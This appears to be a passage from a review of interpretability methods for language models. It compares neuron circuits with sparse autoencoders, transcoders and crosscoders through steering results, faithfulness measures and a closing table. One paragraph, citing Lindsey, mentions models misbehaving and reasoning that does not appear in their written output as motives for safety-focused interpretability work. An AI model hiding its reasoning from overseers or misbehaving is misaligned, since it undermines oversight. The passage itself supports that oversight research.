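Finding the right intervention strength also takes trial and error. In the "DAG" example, reversing the sign of the "say _A" group had only a minor effect on the answer, but setting it to −5 times its original value had a larger one. The "say _A" group contains one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and affects the answer only through other features. A weak result at one strength is poor evidence that a group doesn't matter. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model, which might reduce the guesswork.

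Neurons are simpler steering tools because each one writes a single fixed vector at a single layer. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, with no additional training. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less accurately than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

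### Whether different tools agree

In the MIT license example, two kinds of transcoder gave conflicting explanations of one prediction. Results were more reassuring for a question that requires two facts. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model could first identify Texas and then retrieve Austin, and CLT graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku contain this intermediate step. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the model's answer.

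The step is less likely to be an artifact of the CLT because it appears in different units in different models. The agreement covers only the broad outline, though, and both methods could still be wrong about which features or neurons feed into which. The disagreements over the license and the Copenhagen chain concern that kind of detail.

### Circuits made of plain neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the paper with the Texas neurons, takes its main evidence from a narrower task, matching verbs to their subjects. For example, Llama 3.1 8B should continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does", not "do". Arora and colleagues ranked the model's units by their effect on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether a noun is singular or plural, then tested the highest-ranked units on 40 new pairs.

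In the test, every unit outside the circuit is set to its average activation over the dataset. Suppose the right verb's score exceeds the wrong one's by 4 in the full model and by 0.5 when all units are set to their averages. If the difference is 3.65 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5) ÷ (4 − 0.5) = 0.9. The second measure sets the circuit's units to their averages and leaves the rest of the model intact. If the difference is then 0.85, the same formula gives 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. The paper calls the second measure "completeness", but it is unrelated to the completeness score of an attribution graph. "Faithfulness" here concerns only the model's output.

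Neurons looked much better than in earlier comparisons, partly because the circuits were built from the neurons themselves. Earlier work had used the entries of the MLP's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from many neurons. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of these entries.

The other change was to rank units with RelP instead of integrated gradients. RelP needs one backward pass, while the researchers' version of integrated gradients used ten. It holds the attention patterns, normalization factors and gates fixed, and it halves the credit wherever the model multiplies two numbers. Without halving, each factor in 2 × 3 = 6 would get a credit of 6 (its value times its gradient), for a total of 12 when the output is only 6. With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both measures, and neuron circuits were as small as circuits of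 SAE features.

Ameisen and colleagues had judged neurons less favorably in 2025, finding that both kinds of transcoder substantially outperformed them on every measure. For this comparison, they set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero and raised the threshold until the remaining activations were about as easy to interpret as the features of their smallest dictionaries.

The two findings are compatible because the tests differ in almost every respect. Ameisen and colleagues kept neurons that were strongly active on a varied set of texts, while Arora and colleagues kept those that affected one choice, however active they were. Arora and colleagues also gave the other units their average activations, which preserves whatever the sentences have in common, so the 200 neurons only have to carry the difference between singular and plural. The thresholds Ameisen and colleagues used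 may also have put neurons at a disadvantage, since the rule as described removes all negative activations, which can carry meaning in some models.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs, not with transcoders. Their result is good evidence that a researcher can find small neuron circuits for a narrow task. Goodfire's study of GPT-2's year predictions also supports this, since the neurons had clearer roles than the CLT features. Neither result shows that neurons would match a CLT in explaining ordinary text.

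### What the return to neurons means for multi-layer dictionaries

Cammarata, who rejects superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons, makes the strongest claim against learned dictionaries of any kind. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original image classifier were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a classifier of the same size, trained on the same data, with newer architectural improvements. Cammarata presents the wider argument as a working hypothesis.

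Even if it is right, it removes only one reason to use multi-layer dictionaries. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, a model that writes the same signal at many layers uses different neurons each time, so graphs of neurons have the same long chains as PLT graphs.

The number of neurons is also still high. Tigges and colleagues measured a 2.9% rise in loss when they kept 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selectively used part of each layer. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku uses 235 features per token for the entire model. This isn't a fair comparison, because the models differ and the CLT leaves 21.7% of the MLPs' output unexplained, but the difference in description length is large. The trend inneratom-ai found suggests that the problem may get worse in larger models.

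Tigges and colleagues also draw much of their evidence for a neuron's meaning from other layers, although the neuron itself belongs to one. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and how its output affects later ones, then group these small circuits into a few "modes". Most neurons have either one mode or one that matters far more than the rest. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

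Shone and Dunlap report that neurons' outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. If so, researchers could compare neurons at different layers without first training a crosscoder to match them. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent related concepts. In their account, a model recalls a fact through several interpretable paths, so explaining the recall still means following a signal from layer to layer.

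Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has moved toward work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward describing models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehavior that has already occurred and the growing share of models' reasoning that doesn't appear in their written output. These reasons explain the team's change in priorities but aren't evidence for or against CLTs.

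### The approaches side by side

In this table, "held fixed" refers to what researchers keep constant when they calculate contributions. A code doesn't require them to keep anything constant until they use it to derive an affine map.

| Approach | Unit | Held fixed | What is exact | Main cost | Main known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-pattern codes | On-off pattern of the neurons in a run of layers | The gates | The affine map, in ReLU networks | Codes with thousands of digits | No reliable way to combine the codes of two concepts |
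| Path contributions | A chain of connected neurons or heads | Gates and attention patterns | The sum over all paths | The number of paths multiplies with each layer | Wrong predictions when removing a part flips a gate |
| SAEs | A feature of one layer | Nothing | Nothing, since the reconstruction is approximate | One dictionary per layer | The same concept appears at layer after layer |
| PLTs with attribution graphs | A feature that helps predict one MLP's output | Attention patterns, normalization factors and error terms | The sum of the edges into each feature, for one prompt | One dictionary per MLP | Long chains that lose influence to error nodes |
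| Crosscoders | A feature with one strength for several layers | Nothing | Nothing, since the reconstruction is approximate | About twice the computation of SAEs for equal loss | Features that write to many layers but read from one or two |
| CLTs with attribution graphs | A feature that helps predict the MLP outputs of its own and later layers | The same as for PLTs | The same as for PLTs | A decoder for every pair of layers | Skipping steps that the model takes |
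| Neuron circuits | A single neuron | Gates, attention patterns and normalization factors, when ranking neurons | The activations, with no reconstruction error | Many neurons per token, but no training | Weaker activations that are hard to interpret |
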